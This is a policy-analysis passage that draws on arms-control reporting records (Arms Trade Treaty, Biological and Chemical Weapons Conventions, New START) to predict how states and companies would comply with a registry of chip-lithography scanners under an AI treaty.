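Inspection seems to matter more than a legal duty to report. By October 2025, 64% of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) parties due to report on 2024 had done so. About 54% of the treaty's parties that belong to the UN had also sent the voluntary report to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, compared with six of the roughly 80 UN members outside the treaty (8%). Apparently, states that join a reporting treaty are already willing to report, and the duty adds little. However, many parties used a tick-box on the ATT form to send both reports in one step, which weakens this comparison.

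Reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention has grown without any inspectors, so inspection can't be the whole explanation. The convention's parties sent 17 yearly reports on their laboratories and related work in 1987 and a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025). The 2024 reports came from about 60% of the parties. But without checks, a rise in the number of reports doesn't show that they are true. The Soviet Union was among the early reporters while it was running a huge secret biological weapons programme.

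Reciprocity explains much of New START's punctuality. In 2011, the US official in charge said of the inspections, "We are keeping par with each other," the Arms Control Association reported. Each side knew that if it stopped sharing data, it would lose the other's. For the same reason, both sides stopped within months of each other in 2023. But rivalry alone doesn't lead states to report. SIPRI finds participation in the UN Register particularly low in regions with tension and conflict, where a state that reports gets nothing in return from a neighbour that doesn't.

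The cost of reporting matters for poor countries. Of the 41 ATT parties that had not submitted reports for 2024 by October 2025, 26 were least developed countries, small island states or both. UNIDIR also points to weak or missing national procedures for collecting the data. But France, Austria and Hungary had not reported either, though they can afford the staff to do it. Reporting should be less of a burden for a scanner registry, because countries with EUV or immersion scanners have large companies that already track their machines.

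The number of parties explains less than it seems to. The share of ATT reports that states eventually submitted fell from 87% for 2015 to 69% for 2023, while the number due rose from 61 to 112. Among the original 61 states, however, the rate for 2024 was 83%, according to the ATT Secretariat. The early members therefore still report almost as reliably as before, while only about half of the newer ones report. Having more parties does make at least one leak or late report more likely, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has received first declarations from nearly all of its 193 parties.

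Owners report most willingly when registration benefits them, as it does for lenders with claims on aircraft. But a benefit can also attract false entries. Satellite operators need their governments to file for radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, and the filings cover far more satellites than anyone will launch. Rwanda, for example, filed for about 327,000 satellites in 2021.

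Owners should get the benefit of registering a scanner only after someone has seen the machine. Toolmakers could agree to provide service and parts only for scanners whose frames are registered, so an owner who hid a scanner would have to maintain it without their help. This would do little where export controls had already ended servicing, or where the state built its own machines.

### What the closest precedents predict

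Eight registries are too few to separate these explanations. States accepted inspections mostly where they already cared a lot about the result, so they might have reported well without inspections. The known false declarations and omissions are also only those that somebody discovered, so a registry with weak checks can look more accurate than one with strong checks.

Governments owned most of the items in the arms registries and could order officers to report them, but companies own most scanners. The two closest precedents are therefore the industry declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which governments collect data from private plants for an international body, and the US source-tracking system, in which companies report individual items by serial number. Neither fully matches a scanner registry, because US regulators do not have to satisfy a foreign rival and the chemical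 declarations mainly cover plants and quantities rather than individual items.

Judging by the chemical precedent, some states will probably miss the deadline for the baseline declaration by a year or more unless they pass the necessary laws before the treaty takes effect. Inspectors will probably also find many honest mistakes. They could catch more of these than chemical inspectors do, because they would visit each of about 100 sites every year. Chemical inspectors have typically visited about 240 of roughly 5,000 industrial sites a year, or one in 20.

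The US source-tracking system suggests that companies will do routine reporting well once they risk losing a licence. Neither precedent gives much reason to expect a company to report a scanner that its own government wanted to hide. In Baker's review of nuclear verification, the strongest systems all followed weaker ones, so drafters might also start with a modest registry, provided its rules let inspectors close gaps later.

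The treaty body should judge participation by the share of scanners reported as well as the share of states reporting. Suppose 25 states had covered tools and all but China reported them. The participation rate would be 96%, but the registry would omit about 18% of the assumed fleet of 1,950 scanners, counting only the 343 immersion scanners that China is estimated to have imported.

Russia stopped sending notices under New START when it suspended the treaty in 2023, and New START had no other source for them. If a major state suspended the AI treaty, its own notices would stop too, but a scanner registry would still receive reports from toolmakers in other countries for as long as their engineers had access to the machines.
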